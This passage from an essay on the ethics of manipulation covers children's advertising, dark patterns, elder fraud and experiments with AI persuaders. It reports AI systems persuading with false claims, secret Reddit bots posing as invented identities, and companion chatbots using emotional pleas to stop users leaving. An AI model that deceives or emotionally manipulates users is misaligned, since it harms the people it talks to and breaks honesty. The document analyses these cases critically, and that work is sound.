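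In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, proposed a rule on children's television advertising. Its staff wanted to ban all commercials aimed at children too young to understand them, and to restrict commercials for sugary foods aimed at older children. They also suggested smaller measures, such as warnings that sugar can rot teeth and limits on "host selling", in which a program's presenter or characters promote a product.

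The argument that such advertising is unfair went roughly like this:

1. An adult who sees a commercial knows that the company wants to sell something, and allows for that when judging what it claims.
2. Children of six and under do not understand this bias, and trust commercials indiscriminately.
3. They therefore can't protect themselves in the way that adults can.
4. A company that advertises to them takes advantage of this, which is unfair even if adults would have no complaint about the same commercial.

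The proceeding included 60,000 pages of expert testimony and another 6,000 of oral testimony, according to CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017). The advertising industry lobbied hard against the proposal, and Congress was turning against the FTC more generally. A 1980 article on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, describes congressmen competing to draft laws that would overturn the agency's actions or cut its powers. That year Congress passed a law that, according to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, stopped the FTC from making rules to protect children from advertising that exploits their trust. In *Why is the Government Protecting Corporations That Prey on Kids?* (1999), Nader wanted Congress to repeal it.

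By 1981 the FTC's staff had concluded that a ban on advertising to young children could not work, because young children watch many programs alongside older people. The agency ended the proceeding that year without making a rule, although the staff still held that children of six and under did not understand the bias in commercials.

Children's advertising is the closest thing to a test of the parity premise, because the same company can show the same commercial to a six-year-old and to her grandmother, and the gap between the company and the child is much larger. The FTC's staff and the APA's psychologists thought the complaint about showing it to the child was stronger because of that gap. If the concept of manipulation applied less as gaps grew, or if a large gap cancelled the presumption against manipulation, that complaint should be weaker.

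A defender of the parity premise could answer that the official charge was unfairness, not manipulation, and that people may just dislike companies profiting from the weak or worry about children's teeth. Concern about teeth can't fully explain the objection, since the APA's proposed ban covered all television advertising to young children, including commercials for harmless toys. Dislike of profiting from the weak is harder to rule out. But a shop that puts a toy on a shelf, where a six-year-old may see it and ask for it, also profits from her, and neither proposal would have stopped it. Both proposals targeted a method of influencing children that relies on their not knowing its purpose, which a critic could reasonably call manipulation.

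The size of the gap doesn't make every influence on the child suspect. Suppose her father tells her that carrots are what rabbits eat before a race. He is using much the same appeal as the cereal company, and she understands his purpose no better. Hardly anyone would want to ban that. He has a parent's authority over what she eats, and he wants her to eat carrots for her own sake.

Much of the long fight over the FTC's proposal was about what a government agency should be allowed to forbid, so it supports the reliability reading of the parity premise less than it might seem to. People who agree that a six-year-old doesn't see through a commercial can still disagree about whether an agency should ban it. Governments elsewhere did act. Quebec restricted advertising to children in 1980, and Sweden later banned television advertising to children under 12. The different age limits show uncertainty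 about when protection should end, but none of these governments protected older children more than younger ones.

### Screens designed to get a yes

Adults can also agree to things without understanding them, particularly online. "Dark patterns" are screens designed to confuse users, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into doing something. The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz and his former student Jamie Luguri, who has a doctorate in psychology, tested such designs on large samples of American adults. Strahilevitz (2022) described the experiments to California's privacy regulator in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*.

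In the first experiment, participants spent ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. The researchers then told them that an algorithm had found them especially concerned about privacy, and that they had been signed up for a data protection plan. The plan would be free at first and then have a monthly fee, though they could cancel at any time. None of this was true, but participants thought real money was at stake until the researchers explained everything at the end.

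The experiment randomly assigned people to a control group that saw no dark patterns, a mild version or an aggressive version. In the mild version, the screen offered "Accept and Continue (Recommended)", which was already ticked, or "Other options". People who chose "Other options" then had to select "I do not wish to protect my data or credit history" to refuse. The aggressive version began the same way, but anyone who tried to refuse had to get through up to three more screens about identity theft, each with a ten-second countdown. They then saw another prompt, where choosing "No, cancel" counted as accepting the plan.

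| Result | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11% | 26% | 42% |
| Accepted, if people who quit count as refusing | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The aggressive version signed up the most people, but it made many of them angry, and about 11% left the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance and caused almost no more anger than the control. Strahilevitz considers mild dark patterns the most insidious because a company can use them without losing customers.

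People who accepted the plan were in no worse a mood than the control group, and all of the bad feeling came from people who refused it. Anger therefore seems to have reflected how annoying the obstacles were rather than how well they worked. A company that waited for complaints would hear mostly from customers it had failed to steer.

The experiment is also an incomplete test of the disclosure principle, because participants reported their moods before the researchers told them about the method. The researchers could have tested it better by asking about their moods again a few minutes after telling them.

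In a second experiment, with 3,777 participants, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested other tricks. One group saw an offer of a free month on a page that gave the price in small grey print at the bottom. Another read that only three trial memberships were left and that the offer would end in 60 seconds. Both groups finished in a better mood than the control group.

Half of the participants also had to answer this question: "Would you prefer not to decline this free data protection and credit history monitoring?" A third of them said yes, which meant accepting the plan. When asked what they had done, only half of those who accepted knew that they had. The others can't have judged the plan worth having, so their acceptance clearly failed to track reasons.

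The price made little difference. When the plan cost $8.99 a month, 19.8% of participants accepted it, and when it cost $38.99, 17.3% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is partly understandable, because the plan included a free month and nearly three-quarters said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel when it ended. Strahilevitz thinks many of them would not have got round to cancelling.

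Less educated people seemed more vulnerable, though the evidence is mixed. In the second experiment, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no education beyond high school, but only from 17.8% to 22% among those with a university degree. The less educated group still accepted the plan less often, but the dark patterns closed most of the gap. In the first experiment, once the researchers allowed for income and other differences, education mattered in the mild version but not in the aggressive one. Other studies have found no connection between education and the ability to spot dark patterns.

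The researchers needed to know little about the participants in any of these experiments. They assigned the screens at random and invented the supposed finding about each participant's concern for privacy. This kind of influence therefore does not require a large prediction gap, and neither did the fraudster's fake parcel notices.

Some of the effective designs involved no fraud. Strahilevitz points out that obstructing or nagging people rarely amounts to fraud. He told the regulator that California's privacy law reaches further than fraud, because under it agreement obtained through dark patterns "does not constitute consent". If Sommers's respondents are a guide, the law is stricter than popular opinion, since most of them thought that people who agree because of a lie have still consented.

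Strahilevitz proposes a symmetry principle for regulators. If a company asks "Are you sure?" when someone refuses, it must ask the same when someone accepts. If it announces how many customers accepted an offer, it must announce just as prominently how many declined. An inspector can check this by counting screens and comparing type sizes, without knowing what the designers intended or how clever they were. The principle works less well for a commercial or a conversation, which may have no second path to compare. Strahilevitz also allows companies to obstruct options that few customers want, so an inspector would still need some idea of what customers prefer.

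### The Amazon Prime settlement

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over designs of this kind, accusing it of enrolling millions of people in Prime, its paid membership, without their consent and deliberately making it hard to leave. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the court ruled shortly before the trial that Amazon had collected customers' billing details before disclosing important terms, but left other questions open, including whether customers had given informed consent. Clicking a button marked "End Membership" did not end the membership, and customers had to confirm three times that they wanted to cancel.

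Amazon settled the FTC's lawsuit over Prime on September 25, 2025, the fourth day of the trial, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrollments and delayed cancellations had affected 35 million people, and it quoted Amazon documents in which someone called subscription driving "a bit of a shady world". Amazon must now give customers a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one that said "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and let them cancel by the same method they used to join. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reports that neither the company nor its executives admitted guilt. Amazon said it works hard to make joining and cancelling clear and simple.

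### Whether advertising overrides choice

Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary advertising is manipulative. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith called it "the manipulation of consumer desire" and compared its target to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts one day and orange squash the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have mostly objected to advertising that gives buyers no information. Roger Crisp argued in 1987 that such advertising can be manipulative. Robert Arrington had argued in 1982 that, in practice, advertising very seldom manipulates people or undermines their autonomy (their control over their own choices).

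The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because something can be possible but rare. The deeper disagreement is about when a desire is a person's own. Suppose a woman sees an advertisement in which hikers laugh on a mountain, and she starts to want the expensive jacket they are wearing. She knows she will mostly wear it on the bus. She thinks about this, decides she likes the idea of the jacket anyway, and buys it.

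Someone on Arrington's side could say that the desire is hers, wherever it came from, because she has considered and accepted it. People get most of their tastes from others, and we still consider a man's love of jazz his own if his brother introduced him to it. Someone on Crisp's side could reply that she accepted the desire without knowing how the advertisement produced it. If she learned from the agency's notes that it had aimed the campaign at people who feel their lives are dull, she might regret the purchase.

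Her reaction to the notes is a better guide than her satisfaction with the jacket because, as Gorin points out, influence can shape approval too. If the notes didn't change her mind, Arrington's side would have the stronger argument about this buyer, though the answer could differ for another customer. Neither position implies that the agency's greater skill exempts it from criticism.

The power of advertising also affects how often it overrides choice. Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence in 1997 and concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that critics vastly overestimate its influence. The Encyclopedia's 2026 revision similarly says that people's ideas about the power of subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning are "almost certainly wildly exaggerated". But Phillips was writing before companies could collect much data about individual customers, so his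 evidence can't establish how well they can now exploit such data.

Psychological targeting means fitting a message to the personality, mood or worries of the person who receives it. Its strength is easy to misjudge. Suppose an ordinary advertisement persuades 20 out of every 10,000 people to buy a jacket, and versions matched to personality persuade 26. Sales have risen by 30%, which could be very valuable to the company, but the matching has persuaded only six more people in every 10,000.

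A fair test would also compare the matched message with the best single message the company could have sent to everyone. If the comparison message were dull, the matched one might do better only because it was better written. Even a large effect would not show whether the company had manipulated anyone. A shop that learns a customer is anxious could send her a plain account of its returns policy, which would probably reassure her and increase sales, or it could send her a countdown clock to rush her into buying.

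## Field tests and victim surveys of elder fraud

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, 59% more than the year before, according to the Federal Bureau of Investigation's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The total comes from 201,266 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), with an average loss of $38,500. Fake investments accounted for $3.5 billion and fake technical support for $1 billion.

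People condemn such fraud unusually firmly, but it is hard to tell how much of that verdict concerns manipulation.

### What the reported losses leave out

The FBI's total includes some crimes that involve little persuasion, such as ransomware, which locks a computer until its owner pays. It leaves out victims who never complained and those who did not give their age. The FTC, which collects complaints separately, received reports of about $3 billion in losses from the same age group in 2025. It estimated the true losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Older Americans Report $3B Lost to Fraud in 2025* (2026). The upper estimate is nine times the lower, so the amount older people lose is very uncertain.

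Some victims keep quiet because they are ashamed, and others don't know that anything is wrong. National Law Review's *FTC and DOJ Report on Older-Adult Consumer Fraud* (2026) reports that the FBI contacted 10,143 victims of fraudulent cryptocurrency investments between July 2025 and June 2026, and that 77% had not realized the investment was a scam.

The average loss is also misleading because a few victims lose very large sums. In the FTC's data, losses of at least $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports but 70% of the money lost. The median loss was only about $900, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026).

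Older people also reported losing money less often than younger people, though they lost more each time. The FTC found the same pattern a year earlier and suggested that older people may be better at avoiding losses, or more inclined to report a fraud that failed.

### A telephone call from a false agency

Complaints only record fraud that victims notice and report. To avoid this problem, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, staged a scam without taking any money. They tried it on 644 members of the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a long-running study of older people around Chicago, recruited mostly from retirement communities and subsidized housing. On average, the participants were almost 86 years old and had 16 years of schooling; 78% were women and 92% were white.

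The participants had agreed to yearly clinical and cognitive tests, but the researchers did not ask for their consent to this experiment because it depended on deceiving them. A university review board approved it.

The researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force". In October and November 2021, they sent each participant two letters about a possible breach of the records behind their Social Security (state pension) and Medicare (health insurance) benefits. They also emailed the 223 participants whose email addresses they had. A live agent tried to phone everyone twice. The agent claimed to those who answered that there was suspicious activity on their file and asked whether they had authorized it.

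| Response | Participants | Had dementia | Financial literacy (0–100) | Scam awareness (1–7, higher is less aware) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never answered or called | 441 (68.5%) | 14.3% | 74.7 | 2.17 |
| Responded but was suspicious | 97 (15.1%) | 4.1% | 80.0 | 2.25 |
| Complied | 106 (16.4%) | 14.2% | 72.8 | 2.55 |

Participants counted as having complied if they raised no doubts, confirmed details about their account or gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Only 203 people spoke to the agent, and about half of them complied. Of the 17 who telephoned the agency themselves, 12 complied. Nearly three-quarters of those who complied gave the agent personal information, and close to 5% of all participants gave the four digits.

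Yu and colleagues think real fraudsters would succeed more often, because they use the names of real agencies and press their victims harder. That seems likely, although some people who would confirm an address to a stranger would still refuse to send money. Members of a research project may also be more used to answering questions from officials than most people are.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested how older people respond to phishing emails written by AI. Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to get people to open a link or reveal information. The researchers recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California and sent them one to three emails each. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link.

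The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful. Clicking a link also doesn't mean they would have lost money. The study also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the messages more effective.

### Most of those who complied did not have dementia

Of the 106 people who complied with the false agency, 15 had dementia, and some of them may not have understood the call. A few of the other 91 may have had milder cognitive problems. Dementia was about as common among those who complied as among those who never answered the phone, and much rarer among those who became suspicious. Yu and colleagues suggest that people may need a certain level of cognitive ability to respond to any caller, honest or not.

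The people who complied had lower scam awareness than both other groups, even when the researchers excluded everyone with dementia. After that exclusion, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant. For many of these people, the problem therefore looks more like a lack of skill in recognizing scams than an inability to understand what the caller said.

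The evidence isn't conclusive. On a seven-point scale of scam awareness, the people who complied differed from the suspicious group by only 0.3 points, and most of them were fairly aware of scams. Low awareness might also be an early sign of failing judgment, in which case the same person would have both.

*The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* reports interviews with older people in Hong Kong, two of whom saw through suspicious calls without needing any technical knowledge. When a caller told one of them that they had won a lucky draw and asked for their name and identity number, the interviewee replied that the organizers would already have the name. The other dealt with callers who say "Guess who I am" by reasoning that real friends very rarely ask that.

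Researchers have reached no consensus on whether older people are more susceptible to fraud, according to Yang, Zhang and Yu (2024), in *Age differences in trust and fraud*. Many people assume that age itself makes someone an easy victim. In a survey of 1,000 adults for AARP, an American organization for people over 50, 49% believed that scammers victimize older people more often than younger ones. In June 2020, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021), in *Susceptibility to COVID-19 Scams*, showed five fraudulent offers to 210 adults. The 63 participants aged 65 to 84 were no more willing to respond than younger participants, and they saw fewer benefits in the offers. But they were a small group of people who do online studies, and few can have been as old as Yu's participants.

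### The stages of a long fraud

Yu's agent had a few minutes with each person, while many of the costliest frauds last for weeks or months. In cryptocurrency investment fraud, criminals persuade people to put digital money into fake investments. This fraud cost Americans of all ages $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes most of it to gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work for them. The person sending the messages may therefore be no better at persuasion than the victim. Much of the skill belongs to the organization, which can learn from thousands of earlier conversations.

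The table combines the FBI's account of investment fraud with the FTC's warnings about callers who impersonate banks and officials. A particular fraud may skip a stage or change the order.

| Stage | What happens | Principle it breaks most clearly |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A stranger with an invented identity writes by text, social media or a dating app | Authority: the victim agreed to talk to someone who does not exist |
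| Trust | The stranger seems knowledgeable, and a fake website shows the victim growing profits | Reasons: the profits are not evidence of anything |
| Isolation | The fraudster tells the victim to keep the matter from family and what to say to the bank | Growth: the victim loses the people who could help her judge |
| Urgency | The money is supposedly in danger and she must move it at once | Disclosure: the fraudster can't admit why she has to hurry |
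| Repeated payment | When she tries to withdraw her money, she has to pay "taxes" and "fees" first | Interest: every payment makes her poorer |

Most stages break several principles, and a fraudster could not reveal his aim at any of them. The trust stage is the hardest to judge by itself. Someone who watched only the third week might see a friendly man asking a widow about her garden and accurately explaining how interest rates work. Like Gorin's liar, he is telling the truth only to prepare for a lie, but an observer would have to see the later stages to know that.

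Isolation matters because the fraudster's advantage depends on the victim's state of mind. A widow who believes that her savings will vanish by five o'clock may not stop to wonder why a bank would want her to buy gift cards. Her sister, who is no cleverer but isn't frightened, might see the problem immediately. By insisting on secrecy, the fraudster keeps the widow from consulting her sister.

Money Talks News repeats two FTC rules that apply to these stages. A government agency will never tell people to move their money to protect it, and will never ask them to keep a conversation secret. People can use these rules without working out whether the caller is lying about anything else.

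After victims discover a fraud, the same criminals or others may defraud them again by offering to recover the lost money for a fee. People over 60 made 2,529 complaints about such offers in 2025, with losses of $541 million, although that figure may include what they lost in the original fraud.

### Taking away the theft, the weakness or the lie

Fraud combines lies, theft and often a vulnerable target. Removing one of these at a time shows how much each contributes to the verdict.

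In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the agent lied to very old people, some of whom had dementia, and used an approach much like a fraudster's, but nobody lost any money. Most people would probably judge the researchers far less harshly than they would judge a criminal. A participant could still reasonably object that the project had let a stranger frighten her about her pension without her permission. The researchers planned to explain everything to the participants afterwards, which a fraudster could not do. The pandemic disrupted this work, and they had not finished it when they published their results almost two years later.

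Removing the target's weakness makes much less difference. Weakness may make fraud worse, but people condemn fraud even without it. People in their forties reported almost $3 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, and people would not excuse a swindler because his victim was a 45-year-old auditor.

Now suppose there is no lie. A woman visits a lonely widower every afternoon, and he begins to pay her bills. She has never claimed to be fond of him or promised him anything. But she has noticed that he pays more when she says she may be busy next week, so she says it often, and truthfully. She is manipulating him under several of the definitions, but people's judgments would be less firm than if she had lied. Some would call this exploitation, while others would say that he is paying for company and knows it.

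People therefore judge con artists firmly in large part because con artists lie and steal. Like despots, they are an easy case to agree on, so agreement about them is only weak evidence against the reliability reading of the parity premise.

Fraud is a better counterexample to the claim that manipulation adds nothing to the wrong. Suppose a burglar takes $38,500 from a widow's safe, and a false investment adviser takes the same amount from her neighbor over three months. The neighbor made every payment herself and, on the adviser's instructions, lied to her daughter about where she had been. Unlike the widow, she has to live with having helped the thief, and she may no longer trust her own judgment.

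AARP and the FINRA Foundation's *Blame and Shame in the Context of Financial Fraud* (2022) describes this kind of shame. The foundation, which also collaborated on Yu's experiment, is part of the organization that oversees American brokerage firms. One victim wrote on social media of being "blinded by the cuteness" and making excuses for everything that looked suspicious. A former prosecutor described victims who became depressed and never recovered. Such accounts suggest that the method itself does harm, but some of the shame may come from how other people treat victims.

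### How far people blame the victim

In a national survey of 1,000 adults for AARP and the FINRA Foundation, 32% agreed with the statement, "Honestly if you fall victim...a lot of that is on you." AARP's *How Shame Could Cost You Money* reports that 53% saw victims as blameworthy by a broader measure, though 85% believed that fraud can happen to anyone, so many respondents must have held both views.

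People may be kinder when they know the victim. In January 2022, NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,014 adults aged 50 and over for AARP. Of the 17% who said an older loved one had lost money to a scam, 57% chose a statement blaming the scammer as the closest to their own view. The others did not necessarily blame the victim, since some may have been angrier with a bank. The two surveys also asked different questions of different age groups, so comparing them proves little. AARP is also not neutral, since it campaigns against blaming victims.

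People who handle fraud cases often point out that the victim cooperated. One bank executive told the researchers that he had opposed reimbursing some customers because they had authorized the payments, and that "you have to take some personal responsibility." Kathy Stokes of AARP says police officers often tell victims that no crime occurred because the victims gave the money away. These views resemble Sommers's finding that most people think someone has consented even when a lie led to the agreement.

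If observers blame victims because the victims could have refused, they should blame victims with less capacity less. The results for the medicated Jessica are consistent with this, but participants judged whether her agreement counted, not whether she was to blame. The fraud surveys asked about victims in general.

A finding from AARP and the FINRA Foundation complicates the prediction. They describe a stereotype that older people are both more vulnerable to scams and more willing to take part in them, and so directly responsible when they hand over the money. An observer who holds this view notices the victim's weakness and counts it against them. The observer may be thinking of foolishness, which people tend to see as a fault, rather than dementia, which they would see as an illness.

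Observers also know the outcome, so someone reading about the neighbor's investments in a newspaper finds the fake website obviously fake and can easily overlook the adviser's skill. A diagnosis of dementia shows readers why a victim did not resist, but they may not see three months of careful flattery as a reason. They could therefore blame a competent victim of a very skilled persuader more than she deserves.

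Researchers could test this by telling the same story about a woman with dementia, a healthy woman of 82 and an accountant of 35, and describing the fraudster as either clumsy or expert. They would need to ask about the victim and the fraudster separately, because readers can blame the victim without excusing the fraudster, just as someone may think a cyclist careless for leaving her bicycle unlocked and still want the thief in court. If readers blamed the woman with dementia least and condemned her fraudster most, the result would count against the moral reading in the same way as the dispute over children's advertising does.

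### A relative in the same hurry

Caring relatives also use affection and urgency. Suppose the widow is about to give an envelope of cash to a courier, and her grandson telephones. "Gran, I love you," he says. "Please don't give him anything until I get there, and don't answer if that man rings again." Much as the fraudster did, he is trying to alarm her, pressing her to act at once, and asking her to stop talking to someone.

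The grandmother's fear is about something real, and her grandson can tell her exactly why he is in a hurry, because cash is very hard to recover once the courier has gone. He wants her to check his story with the bank, using the number on her statement, whereas the fraudster has told her what to say to the bank and not to tell her family. If she waits and her grandson is wrong about the courier, she can pay tomorrow, but if she pays now and the fraudster is lying, she loses her savings.

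Being a relative is not enough to make his call acceptable. Suppose she wants to give the money to her church, and he makes the same call because he hopes to inherit it. Most people would now object, though he speaks just as lovingly and she is just as easily frightened.

In a harder version, the courier is a criminal, but the grandson doubts that his grandmother will listen, so he tells her that the police have closed her street and nobody can reach the house. She stays indoors and keeps her savings. Many people would forgive him, particularly if he had already tried telling her the truth. But the lie leaves her no better prepared for the next caller, and if she finds out, she may trust his next warning less.

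Banks and brokers can intervene more openly. US rules allow brokerage firms to hold some payments when they suspect that someone is exploiting an older customer. In June 2026, the House of Representatives voted 414 to 2 for a bill that would let certain financial institutions delay transactions for the same reason, according to UA.News' *Americans 60+ report $3 billion in fraud losses*. A delay temporarily overrules the customer without tricking her, and gives the fear time to pass.

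Family members have less access. An executive at a large national bank told AARP and the FINRA Foundation that staff can't discuss a customer's affairs with relatives who are not on the account, although they can contact the police or adult protective services. Brokerage firms ask customers to name a trusted contact whom the firm may call if it suspects exploitation. A widow who named her grandson while she was calm has given him some authority to be involved, which a fraudster can't claim.

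A grandmother targeted by a fraudster may still want to pay after waiting a day and talking to the bank. If she is competent, her grandson can keep arguing with her. If he hides her bank card, he is no longer trying to persuade her, and if he falsely tells her that the bank has lost her account, he is using one of the fraudster's methods.

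## Experiments and incidents with AI persuaders

A fraud gang needs people to type its messages, which limits how many victims it can work on at once. AI systems could remove that limit, and they may also be more persuasive than the people they replace. The study of AI-written phishing emails couldn't test this, but more recent experiments compared AI systems directly with skilled human persuaders.

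### A contest with debating champions

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026 (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system that argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group instead chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

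To find human persuaders, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, averaged about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

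| Persuader | Average shift toward the proposal, compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, reread their own conversations and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used more facts but were not significantly more persuasive. The researchers also found no convincing evidence that any of the 275 people who competed in the first two experiments was better than the AI systems.

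In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so an AI system might not have the same advantage over a doctor or an old friend.

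### More facts rather than better predictions

The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and those systems no longer had an advantage over the coached debaters.

The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the difference, because persuaders who make more claims may also differ in other ways. But human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

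This looks like a gap in both skill and knowledge. If the AI systems had been able to predict how each person would respond to each sentence, they could have used only the two or three claims that would work, and a limit of about 50 words would have reduced their persuasiveness much less. Hackenburg and colleagues consider one possible explanation, that making more claims raises the chance of including an argument that appeals to the listener. If so, the AI systems were a little like a fraudster who sends the same parcel notice to a million phones. People may instead take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, and the experiments can't separate these explanations.

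Even without the limit, the AI systems often failed. Only 48% of the participants who opposed a proposal at the start supported it after talking to an AI system. These systems are therefore far from the one in Byrnes's argument, a persuader that can find the causes of everything a person wants.

A skill gap also depends on how well people notice and resist influence, and the participants did badly at this. How much they felt the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, and false claims seemed to persuade them about as well as true ones. Few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, even if they knew which ones to doubt.

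None of this settles whether the AI systems manipulated anyone. Facts about a policy are relevant to whether to support it, so an accurate AI system could satisfy the reasons principle while changing many minds. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less so. A system that keeps making false claims because they persuade people resembles Gorin's manipulator. The researchers asked participants whether their partner had lied and how much they had learned from it, but those questions differ from asking whether it had manipulated them.

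### Hidden bots on a debating forum

A case from 2025 gives more direct evidence of how people judge AI persuasion. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how AI systems produced 16 possible replies to each post and an AI judge chose the one to publish. Some replies used details about the poster, such as age, ethnicity and politics, which another AI system had guessed from that person's earlier posts. That system's instructions, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

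The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the comments claimed an identity for the writer and 65% appealed to personal experience, which the AI systems did not have.

The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. Most of the critics' complaints fit the authority principle. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team was happy to help researchers who asked first, but that these researchers had not asked and "were actively manipulating members of the subreddit rather than simply observing data". Reddit's chief lawyer said that the experiment broke the company's user agreement and the forum's own rules. Dominique Sprumont, the president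 of a Swiss research ethics commission, raised a similar objection in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. He objected less to the deception itself than to the researchers' willful breach of the rules that members relied on to trust one another.

The disclosure principle also counts against the researchers, who admitted that they could not have done the study if they had told people that an AI wrote the comments. Some of the comments might still have persuaded people who knew this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Such a label would probably not weaken a good argument about rents, but it would show readers that "I am a sexual assault survivor" was false.

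Sara Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that the forum's members may stop using it to test their opinions if they suspect that they are arguing with bots. Her concern is close to the growth principle, applied to a community as well as to individuals.

The researchers defended the experiment mostly by its benefits, arguing that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said that they had checked every comment to make sure it was harmless. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and the findings valuable. Appealing to benefits for society is weaker than a defense under the interest principle, which would have to show that the influence served the forum's members.

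The university later said its ethics committee had advised the researchers in advance to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, although this advice was not binding. Swissinfo reported that the university also said the lead researcher had left before the study began. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish their results.

Most of these complaints would apply equally if graduate students had typed the comments under the same false identities. The students would still have lied about who they were, studied people's old posts and experimented on them without permission. Only the forum's ban on AI comments and Gilbert's worry about bots depend on a machine having written the comments. Readers who commented on Retraction Watch's article disagreed about whether that mattered. One said they could change their mind online only if they believed they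 were talking to a person, while another thought the effect came from the words and their source was irrelevant.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which AI systems argued for conspiracy theories, which seems a worse aim than arguing about rents. But the participants had agreed to take part, knew they were talking to an AI system and had read a warning that some information might be false. The researchers also corrected the false claims before participants left. Consent and disclosure therefore distinguish the two studies better than the content of the arguments does.

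The critics in the ChangeMyView case blamed the researchers, so the case shows that people condemn those who use AI to manipulate others. It is weaker evidence of how people judge an AI system that nobody told to deceive anyone.

### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

AI companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to end a conversation. They ran 200 conversations on each of six apps, in which another AI system played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye.

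On five of the apps, 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never used one. Because the users were simulated, these figures show how the apps respond after a short chat, not how often real users get such replies.

The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. They assigned each person one of six replies to the goodbye, five of them manipulative. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, they also counted how many people reacted with discomfort or annoyance.

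| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average number of messages people sent afterwards | Negative reactions in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | Not counted |
| A plea that it needs the user | 0.93 | 20.8% |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 6.4% |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 10.9% |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 32.6% |
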